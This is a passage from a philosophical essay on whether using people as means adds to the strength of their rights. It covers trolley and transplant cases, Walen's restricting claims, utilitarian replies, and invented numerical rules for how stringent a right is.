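If Parry's judgement is correct, this case supports a separate ground more directly than any other in the debate. Billy suffers the same harm either way, and he had no right to the rescue, so neither harm nor a prior right explains why he has a complaint in only one version. But the judgement is less secure than the one about the surgeon. Someone might say that Sarah was free to draw back, and that her reason for doing so reflects badly on her without wronging Billy. It would be a little odd for Billy to tell her that she could have let him be paralysed to save her arm but not to save five other people's legs. Parry accepts that the case isn't conclusive, since accounts on which using someone depends on intentions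 also have awkward cases.

The third challenge is about property. Suppose the bystander can turn the trolley away from five people and towards Barry only by using Barry's wrench. The plan would fail without Barry's property, so Quong's principle forbids it. Quong accepts this conclusion, though many philosophers find it hard to believe.

| What the agent does | Would it work without the victim and the victim's property? | Does Quong's principle forbid it? |
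|---|---|---|
| Turns the trolley towards one person with a switch | Yes | No |
| Kills a patient for his organs | No | Yes |
| Turns the trolley towards Barry with Barry's wrench | No | Yes |
| Treats the five while Archibald's legs hold the door open | No | Only if Archibald has a right to the medicine or to rescue |
| Lets Billy slide in front of the trolley | No | Only if Billy has a right to rescue |

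Parry then gives a version of the wrench case with a worse result. The trolley is heading for fifteen people. The bystander can turn it towards Barry using Barry's wrench, or towards three other people using a fallen branch that nobody owns. If it is permissible to kill one person as a side effect of saving five, it is presumably permissible to kill three as a side effect of saving fifteen. So the bystander may kill the three but may not kill Barry, only because Barry owns the wrench.

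Parry concludes that we can't decide what people should own without considering how ownership would affect everyone's protection against harm. Parry compares two worlds with the same distribution of property. In World A the means principle protects only people's bodies, and in World B it protects their property too. If Quong is right that ownership can be settled first, a distribution that is fair in World A must also be fair in World B. But in World B, anyone who buys a wrench makes it harder to justify killing them and, by comparison, easier to justify killing their neighbours. The rich would have more of this protection than the poor, whose protection would depend on what the rich bought. Parry thinks the poor could reasonably object to this, and that World B would therefore need a more equal distribution of property or weaker property rights.

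The same could be true of bodies. If people could pay to grow enormous bodies, and the rich were several times the size of the poor, Parry thinks we might have to limit people's rights over their bodies or allow some harmful uses of them.

The poor in World B could object even if no trolley ever ran away, so their complaint needn't be about a higher risk of death. Parry compares it to Kamm's and Nagel's idea that people care about what others are permitted to do to them, not only what others do. A concern with status would then help determine what people own, instead of only protecting what they already own. A welfarist will doubt that anyone has much to complain about if no trolley runs away. Quong could also avoid most of the problem by giving up a small part of his view. Taking a wrench is usually a minor infringement, much like breaking open Thomson's box on the porch, and the trolley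 then kills Barry as a side effect. If we assess the taking and the killing separately, neither looks like pushing a man off a bridge. This change would not answer the first two challenges, because they concern Billy's body.

### Ramakrishnan and Walen on competing claims

Ramakrishnan agrees with Quong that there is a special constraint on using people, and that it must be combined with an account of the claims people have. But on Parry's reading, Ramakrishnan also thinks that using someone can affect how strong those claims are. The five would normally have a strong claim to Sarah's help. That claim is weaker if she can help them only by using Billy's body, so it no longer defeats Billy's claim to an easy rescue.

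Ramakrishnan must then explain why the five patients' claim to Waldo's medicine isn't weaker too, since Waldo reaches them by means of Archibald's legs. One difference is that Waldo gains nothing by leaving Archibald untreated, since Archibald's legs would hold the door open just as well if Waldo cured him. Billy, by contrast, is useful to the five only because Sarah lets the trolley hit him. Quong's test doesn't capture this difference, because it depends only on whether the plan could succeed without the victim.

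On this approach, the five have just as much to lose, and their claim is weaker only because of how Sarah would have to meet it. That is hard to explain by welfare alone. But the approach doesn't explain why the claim should be weaker, and saying that nobody is entitled to benefit from the use of another person doesn't help much.

Walen (2014), in *Transcending the Means Principle*, thinks we don't need a special objection to using people as means. Walen considers the means principle very hard to defend, whether we understand use in terms of intentions or causes, and replaces it with a principle about two kinds of claim. A claim is restricting if respecting it as a right would stop an agent from doing something that would be permissible if the claimant and the claimant's property were absent, and non-restricting otherwise. Walen thinks restricting claims must be substantially weaker than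 non-restricting ones, because only restricting claims threaten to leave other people worse off than if the claimant had never been there.

Ruth's claim is restricting. If she had stayed at home, the stranger could have slammed the door and escaped, so respecting her claim deprives him of an escape he would otherwise have had. If Daniel had stayed at home, the stranger in his building would have had no way out, so respecting Daniel's claim deprives that stranger of nothing he would have had in Daniel's absence. The trolley and transplant cases differ in the same way. The five on the track would survive if there were nobody on the side track, but the five patients would die if the healthy person didn't exist.

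Quinn thinks Daniel's right is unusually strong because of the offensive way the stranger treated him. Walen instead thinks Daniel's claim has its ordinary strength and Ruth's is weaker than usual. If Walen is right, the difference between the two cases is no evidence of a separate interest in not being used, and an interest theorist could readily accept it.

But it is hard to see why Ruth's presence should count against her. She works there, and the stranger doesn't. It seems unfair to treat her claim as weaker because he would have been much better off without her. The same is true of a man who has every right to be on the side track. Walen could say that nobody is blaming Ruth, and that her claim is weaker only because of what others would lose by respecting it. Yet the stranger would also lose his life by respecting Daniel's claim, compared with what would happen if he ignored it. To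 get the result Walen wants, we have to compare both outcomes with what would have happened in the claimant's absence, and the best reason for that comparison may be that other people don't exist for our benefit. If so, Walen's principle depends on something very like Kant's idea.

Walen's principle also concerns the strength of claims more than their source. Daniel's claim against the harmless use of his fingerprint is non-restricting, so it keeps its full strength, but we can't infer from this how strong it was to begin with or why he had it.

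### Whether counting everyone equally is enough

Utilitarians think we should do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally, so they would in principle let the surgeon kill one patient to save five. Critics say that this treats the patient as a mere means. Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, replies that it doesn't. A utilitarian surgeon would give up a great deal, including some of his own well-being, to spare the patient, and nobody makes sacrifices for the sake of something they regard as a mere tool. The surgeon thinks the patient matters as much as each of the five. Chappell compares the case to friends drawing straws for an unpleasant chore, where the loser ends up worse off but it doesn't follow that he counted for less.

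Kamm thinks that utilitarians fail to treat people as ends even when they kill nobody. Suppose you have only enough medicine to save two dying children or one dying pharmacist. If you save the pharmacist, she can make more medicine in time to save three other children. Kamm objects that if you choose her for this reason, you reject the two children because they aren't useful. Chappell replies by replacing the pharmacist with a machine that can copy the medicine in time to save the three. It would be fine to use the machine and save three children instead of two. It can hardly be worse to save a pharmacist along with the same three children.

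This reply is convincing about the pharmacist, but it doesn't carry over to the surgeon. The two children can complain only that someone else got the medicine, which wasn't theirs, whereas the patient can complain that the surgeon took his heart. The short straw is also a poor comparison, because the friends agreed to draw lots. If they had seized a passer-by and entered him in the draw, giving him a fair chance would not have made that right.

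In *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, Kleingeld offers a reading of Kant that explains this complaint. On this reading, you use people merely as means unless you make your use of them conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent. The consent has to be actual, because people often refuse things they could rationally agree to. Derek Parfit argued that a man on a bridge could rationally consent to being pushed off to save five others, so by Kant's standard you wouldn't be using him merely as a means. Kleingeld finds no support in Kant for excusing killing or theft in this way.

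Consent isn't enough, either, if the agent would have gone ahead without it. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects prisoners to dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a devoted utilitarian, genuinely agrees because he thinks the results will help many people. It would be odd to say that the dictator uses every prisoner except him merely as a means, since she treats them all alike and his agreement makes no difference to her.

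The utilitarian surgeon is kinder than the dictator, but like her, he is willing to use people without their consent. He cares whether the patient agrees, since people who are operated on against their will suffer more, but he counts this as one more harm to weigh against the benefits, and he will operate anyway if the benefits are large enough. So treating the patient "merely" as a means can consist in not regarding the patient's refusal as decisive, even if the surgeon doesn't regard the patient as worthless.

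Chappell answers that Kantians and utilitarians agree that everyone matters but disagree about how to respond to that. Accusing utilitarians of failing to meet the Kantian standard is therefore no better than accusing Kantians of failing to count everyone's interests equally. This is fair, and Kleingeld explicitly leaves aside why using people merely as means is wrong. But the Kantian and the utilitarian can agree completely about how much the patient's welfare matters and still disagree about whether the surgeon needs his permission, so whoever is right, they aren't disagreeing about the size of his loss.

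The young men on the mountain are a problem for Kleingeld's standard, because they would have followed the hiker whether or not he agreed. Most of us would allow that. The natural explanation is that a hiker has no right to stop other people from walking where he walks, while the patient has a right to keep his heart. This brings back the question of what belongs to whom, and the welfarist will again say that people own their hearts because owning them is good for them.

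But suppose the patient is old and unhappy, and will die tonight whatever anyone does. Keeping his heart until then will benefit him very little, but he still refuses to give it up. Most people would think the surgeon has to accept this, even with five patients waiting. The welfarist can say that the surgeon should respect the old man's refusal because a general rule of respecting refusals is so valuable to everyone. The old man could fairly reply that he refused because he wanted to keep his own heart, not to defend a rule.

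## How harm and treatment combine to fix a right's strength

The old man has only a few unhappy hours left to lose, but his refusal to give up his heart still seems to bind the surgeon. If a right were only as strong as its holder's potential loss, his would be very weak. So the way the surgeon treats him apparently adds to the right's strength, but it is unclear how much, and whether it adds as much when the harm is small as when it is large. Invented numbers can show what each answer implies.

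### Three rules for using people

Suppose a pinprick does its victim 1 unit of harm, the loss of a finger 10, and death 100. Suppose also that benefits to different people add up, so saving five lives is worth 500. A right's stringency, S, is the level that the benefit of infringing it must exceed for the infringement to be permissible, and h is the harm to the right-holder.

Suppose that when harm is only a side effect, the strength of the right against it equals the harm (S = h). A bystander may then turn the trolley, because the five lives saved are worth 500 and the one lost is worth 100. The stranger may also slam the door on Ruth, because his life is worth 100 and her finger only 10. Lazar's trade-off objection shows that this rule is too permissive, but a stricter one, such as S = 2h, would give the same answers in both cases.

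For harm that comes from using the victim, we can compare three rules.

- The adding rule: S = h + r, where r is a fixed amount for being used.
- The multiplying rule: S = 10h.
- The mixed rule: S = 10h + 2.

The surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, so the patient's right must have a stringency of at least 500. Under the adding rule, r must therefore be at least 400. Suppose again that a child is dying behind Daniel's gate, and the lock opens only to a drop of his blood. Pricking Daniel's finger harms him by 1, so his right has a stringency of at least 401, while the child's life is worth only 100. The adding rule therefore forbids you to prick him, even if four children were dying there, which hardly anyone could accept.

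The multiplying rule gives the patient's right a stringency of 1,000 and Daniel's right against the pinprick a stringency of 10, so you may save the child and the surgeon may not operate. But it gives a right against harmless use no stringency, so a stranger may press the sleeping Daniel's finger to the reader just to save himself a short walk. Under the mixed rule, Daniel's right against this has a stringency of 2, which rules out trivial reasons but doesn't stop anyone from saving a life. The table gives each right's stringency in brackets.

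| What the agent does | Benefit | S = h + 400 | S = 10h | S = 10h + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills a patient to save five people | 500 | Impermissible (500) | Impermissible (1,000) | Impermissible (1,002) |
| Pricks Daniel's finger to save a child | 100 | Impermissible (401) | Permissible (10) | Permissible (12) |
| Cuts off Daniel's finger to save one life | 100 | Impermissible (410) | Impermissible (100) | Impermissible (102) |
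| Uses his fingerprint harmlessly to save a life | 100 | Impermissible (400) | Permissible (0) | Permissible (2) |
| Uses his fingerprint harmlessly to avoid a pinprick | 1 | Impermissible (400) | Permissible (0) | Impermissible (2) |

### What the results depend on

The adding rule fails however much worse death is than a pinprick, even if it is a million times worse. To stop the surgeon from killing one person to save five, r must be worth at least four deaths. An r that large is more than enough to stop you from pricking someone's finger to save one life.

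It does depend on adding up benefits to different people. If we never did this, nobody's gain from the transplants would exceed 100, so S = h would already forbid killing the patient. But S = h would then forbid turning the trolley too, leaving no difference between the two cases to explain. Excluding only small gains, such as sparing other people a pinprick, wouldn't be enough to defend the adding rule, because the five lives would still count in full.

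Another assumption is that r is the same for every use. Someone could say that r is 400 for taking a heart but only 5 for taking a drop of blood, because the right to one's heart is more important. Lazar's view that some rights are more disrespectful to violate than others suggests something similar. But if the right to a heart is more important because people need their hearts more, then r still depends on harm, measured by what people usually lose when someone infringes that kind of right rather than by what this victim loses.

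The multiplier doesn't have to be ten either. With the fixed amount at 2, any whole multiplier from 10 to 97 would give the same five verdicts. A higher multiplier would raise the number of lives that justify killing someone for their organs, from eleven with a multiplier of 10 to ninety-eight with a multiplier of 97. Few people have firm views about what that number should be, and those few disagree with each other.

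### Kagan's warning about adding

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In an example by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Smith and Jones seem equally bad, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

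Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to arguments of this kind because they assume that each morally relevant factor makes its own separate contribution, so that a factor which makes no difference in one pair of cases makes no difference anywhere. But one factor may multiply or cancel another. For example, pushing a murderous attacker into a pit may be no worse than failing to warn him about it, even though pushing an innocent walker in would be much worse than failing to warn her. The attacker's guilt seems to remove the moral difference between pushing and failing to warn.

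The same is true of the driver who runs over a man because she is late and the driver who uses a man's body to slow her car. Their murders seem equally bad, but that doesn't show that using people never matters. The contrast between Ruth and Daniel also doesn't show that it always matters by the same amount, because the harm is the same in both cases.

Kagan's warning also applies to the mixed rule, which fits five invented cases. Being used might matter a lot in some kinds of case and not at all in others, and perhaps no formula covers them all. Someone can think Daniel's complaint has its own basis without producing such a formula.

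### Separate ground without separate weight

Under the mixed rule, using someone raises the stringency of their right from h to 10h + 2, so the treatment adds 9h + 2. It adds 902 if the victim dies, 11 for a pinprick and 2 if there is no harm. Because this addition grows with the harm, the relational interest has no separate weight apart from the fixed 2.

The relational interest matters more when the victim loses more, but this doesn't make it an interest in welfare, because what gives a reason its weight can differ from what makes it a reason. A friend who lies to you about your savings betrays you more seriously than one who lies about the price of a scarf. The betrayal is worse because more money is at stake, but it isn't a further loss of money. Similarly, taking a heart may be a graver failure of respect than taking a drop of blood, even if respect matters for its own sake.

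McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, describes reasons with this structure. He imagines a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires or expectations. He thinks the only reason to spare it suffering is that suffering is bad. With a person, there is also a reason of respect, based on the person's moral status. Suppose we can prevent either 100 units of suffering for the creature or 90 for a person. McMahan doubts that we should add a fixed amount to the 90, because the reason of respect should be stronger when the person's suffering would be worse. If status doubled the importance of the suffering, the person's 90 would count as 180 and we should help the person.

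Doubling 90 gives the same total as adding a reason of respect also worth 90. McMahan suspects that the second description is better, on which we add two reasons and the reason of respect grows with the suffering. We can also write the mixed rule as ten times the harm plus 2, or as the harm, h, plus a separate reason worth 9h + 2. We can't tell from the arithmetic which description is right. The reason of respect in McMahan's example concerns the status that all persons share, so it would strengthen Ruth's right as much as Daniel's. But the example shows that a reason's strength can depend on the amount of harm even when the reason is about something else.

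Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, suggests why disrespect would grow with the harm. Suppose two people each shoot a stranger dead, but one shot had a 90 per cent chance of killing and the other only 10 per cent. Lazar thinks the riskier killing is worse, partly because it undervalues the victim's standing and interests more seriously. If disrespecting people includes undervaluing their interests, people who disregard weightier interests will usually show more disrespect. The surgeon would then show more disrespect by treating the patient's whole future as available to him than you would by treating a drop of Daniel's blood as available to you.

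This is hard to reconcile with Lazar's claim elsewhere that a man who breaks one person's nose and bruises another's cheek disrespects them equally. That claim may be right if disrespect consists only in ignoring a right. But if one violation can undervalue someone's interests more than another does, breaking a nose would seem to show more disrespect than bruising a cheek.

A welfarist could also accept the mixed rule by treating the extra 9h + 2 as a further loss to the victim. But this again implies, absurdly, that people should prefer certain death in an accident to a modest risk of the surgeon killing them. Someone who grounds the right in status can avoid this implication, because they can say that the surgeon needs a much better justification than the bystander even if death is no worse for the patient.

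### Whether all killings are equally wrong

The mixed rule gives the wrong answer about the old man. Under this rule, if his last hours are worth 0.1 to him, his right to his heart has a stringency of 3, and the surgeon may kill him to save a single patient. If those hours will be painful, h may be negative, and his right gets weaker the more pain he faces. Yet McMahan thinks that killing someone who understands that her future will be mostly bad, and still wants to live, wrongs her even if it benefits her.

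McMahan considers a more general version of the problem in *Killing and Equality* (1995). One soldier wantonly kills Young, who is 20, and another kills Old, who is 90 and had only weeks or months to live. Young loses far more, but most people think the two killings are equally wrong. If harm and disrespect were both reasons against killing and their weights added up, killing Young would be worse, because the disrespect is the same and the harm is greater. McMahan concludes that harm and respect are "not additive in these cases".

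McMahan tests whether we judge the killings equally wrong only because the soldiers seem equally wicked. He supposes that Young's killer enjoys it, while Old's killer hates it but fears his comrades' ridicule, and he still finds the two acts equally wrong. He holds to this even though we should save Young if we could stop only one soldier, because he thinks what we should prevent depends mainly on the consequences. For example, it may be better to stop an accidental gas explosion that would kill fifty people and slightly injure a few more than a terrorist bomb that would kill fifty, though only the bombing is wrong.

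The amount of harm matters when nobody dies. If one soldier causes a villager ten minutes of moderately severe pain and another causes an hour of agony, the second act is clearly worse, although both show disrespect. McMahan admits he can't explain the difference. He suggests that the amount of harm becomes irrelevant only when an act helps cause a death, the victim is a person, and the act is wrong all things considered.

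The last condition allows harm to matter when killing is permissible. Suppose a runaway train will kill hundreds of people unless we divert it towards either Young or Old. McMahan finds it plausible that we should divert it towards Old. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), he reports that many liberals would toss a coin because they think each person should have an equal chance of surviving. If McMahan is right about both the soldiers and the train, harm doesn't determine how much it takes to justify killing someone, but it may determine whom we should kill once killing is justified. Respect would then have separate weight in killings, though not in cases of pain.

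McMahan also raises, but does not solve, the problem of who is owed this respect. If respect depends on psychological capacities and is all or nothing, a growing child must at some point go from being owed none to being owed as much as anyone, although the child's mind develops gradually. If respect comes in degrees, killing a clever adult might be worse than killing a dull one.

Our reaction to the soldiers may also reflect something other than stringency. *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* points out that we should feel more guilt about a more serious wrong, and may deserve more punishment for it. Courts have good reasons to punish both soldiers alike, since nobody wants judges to decide how much a victim's remaining years are worth. But it wouldn't follow that Old's right is as hard to override as Young's.

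In *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, Karhu treats an act as more wrong the harder the objection to it is to outweigh, so his argument is directly about stringency. He mentions the German Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 rejection of a law that would have allowed the state to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. If all killings of persons are equally wrong, the fact that the passengers would almost certainly have died within minutes anyway does not make killing them any less wrong.

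Karhu calls McMahan a prominent defender of this view, though McMahan says his 2002 book neither endorsed nor challenged it. Karhu argues against the view by comparing killing with knocking people unconscious.

- Killing someone a month before they would have died is as wrong as knocking them unconscious for that last month.
- Knocking someone unconscious for the last month of their life is as wrong as knocking them unconscious for a month in the middle of it.

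If both of Karhu's claims are true, killing someone with a month left to live is only as wrong as causing a month's coma. If all killings are also equally wrong, then killing someone with fifty good years left is no worse than causing a month's coma, which is absurd. Suppose that killing someone in order to use them can be justified only by a benefit of more than 1,000, however long they have left to live. If fifty years are worth 100, a month is worth about 0.17, and the mixed rule gives the right against a month's coma a stringency of about 4. Karhu's two claims would make the 1,000 and the 4 equal.

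A defender of equal wrongness might say that killing is special because it ends someone's existence. Karhu replies with the case of a driver rushing to hospital who presses a button that divides a pedestrian into two people, like an amoeba, and puts them safely on either side of the road. Arguably the original pedestrian no longer exists, but the driver hasn't done anything much like running her over. The defender therefore needs a more exact account of what killing takes away. There may still be one, because the pedestrian has two successors who can carry on her life, while a murder victim has none.

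It may be easier to deny that a coma at the end of life is like one in the middle. Someone who wakes after a month can return to their plans, while someone who never wakes has lost consciousness permanently. But suppose a nurse gives a dying man a sedative without asking, and he sleeps through his last ten minutes. The nurse has wronged him, but surely not as gravely as the soldier wronged Young. If permanent unconsciousness is as bad as death, it is hard to see how killing him ten minutes early could be as wrong as killing Young.

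So killings are probably not all equally wrong. But the old man's refusal can still bind the surgeon, as long as the right not to be killed for one's organs remains very strong when its holder has little left to lose. The mixed rule can't explain that strength, because its fixed amount is only 2. A fixed amount of 500 for killing would protect the old man, but we would then have to explain why the amount is so much larger for killing someone than for using their fingerprint.

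### Quong's stringency principle

Under Quong's stringency principle, the proportionate level of force against a wrongful attacker is equivalent to the stringency of the right the attacker threatens. His measure of force takes account of harm, the victim's moral status and the attacker's "mode of agency", such as whether the attacker harms someone as a means or as a side effect. It therefore combines material and relational considerations.

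*Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the “Stringency Principle”*, by Uwe Steinhoff, discusses an example in which Quong considers only harm. Albert is about to break Betty's arm, which would do her 30 units of harm. If he could permissibly break it only to spare someone else more than 120 units, her right has a stringency of 120, and she may inflict up to 120 units on him to stop him. If Albert threatens only to break her finger, Quong expects us to agree that she may not kill him. We may presumably break one innocent person's finger to save another's life, so the right isn't strong enough to permit killing to defend it. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, similarly thinks it disproportionate to kill even a highly culpable attacker merely to avoid a painful bruise.

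The principle has a surprising result when combined with the mixed rule. Suppose the strangers in Ruth's and Daniel's buildings are ordinary burglars running off with some cash, so that neither has any justification. Ruth's right has a stringency of 10 and Daniel's has 102. If the burglar's death counts as 100, Daniel may kill to save his finger, but Ruth may do no more than take a finger from her burglar. It is hard to believe that being used makes such a difference to self-defence. Either the mixed rule gives use too much weight, or the strength of a right against a greater good isn't a good guide to how much force someone may use to defend it.

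Steinhoff argues for the second conclusion. His first counterexample involves a promise. Albert has often risked his life for Betty, but a family illness makes him liable to fits in which he tries to break people's arms. He promises to overcompensate her if he ever breaks hers, and she promises not to use more than 30 units of force against him in return. Her right still has a stringency of 120, but using 120 units of force would now violate Albert's right that she keep her promise. This isn't a serious problem for Quong, who could say the principle applies only when no such agreement reduces the force a defender may use.

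Steinhoff's deeper objection is that Betty's right is a right against Albert, so we should measure it by how much harm Albert would have to avert from himself, not from an innocent third person. Anyone who thinks that Betty may kill Albert to save her finger will deny that he may break her finger to stop her. The principle would then only repeat whatever view of self-defence we started with. Steinhoff also mentions another possible measure, the compensation that an infringer would owe.

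Quong could reply that we want to know how strong Betty's right is before we consider Albert's wrongdoing. That makes sense if we are asking whether her right gives way to a greater good, since the people who would benefit are usually innocent. It is less obvious that the strength we find this way should limit what she may do to Albert, who isn't innocent.

Culpability creates a further difficulty. Steinhoff compares a mugger who acts freely with one who acts under severe threats from someone else. Their victims have equally strong rights, but it seems we should defend ourselves less harshly against the threatened mugger, who has a full excuse. In *Mortal Mistakes*, Christie (2022) raises a related objection to Quong's later view that people become liable to defensive harm by treating others as if they lacked rights. Suppose Albert diverts a trolley towards Betty because he hates her, ignoring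 good but misleading evidence that this will save five people. The evidence would justify diverting the trolley even though Betty has her usual rights, so on Quong's account Albert isn't liable, but Christie thinks he should be. Both objections suggest that how much force a victim may use depends partly on the attacker's motives or excuses, not only on the strength of the victim's right.

### Whether rights have any set strength

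All these formulas leave open whether an act needs extra justification simply because it infringes a right. Rumbold doubts that it does. He thinks we can't tell how strong a right is merely from knowing that it is a right. In the British Library, readers reserve desks by leaving books on them. Rumbold thinks this gives them something like a property right, and that other people have a duty not to move the books. But almost any other moral consideration would justify moving them.

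Rumbold argues that such a weak claim can still settle what we should do when nothing else is at stake, in answer to the objection that it isn't a right at all. A right that is overridden can also explain why a justified act may leave someone with a complaint, as with Thomson's box on the porch. This explanation doesn't require every right to be hard to override.

If Rumbold is right, the extra 2 in the mixed rule can't be a fixed amount added for infringing any right, because it would then apply to the reader's right to the desk too. It seems fine to move someone's books to avoid a pinprick, but not to move a sleeping man's hand. The extra strength of Daniel's right must therefore have something to do with the fact that it is his hand.
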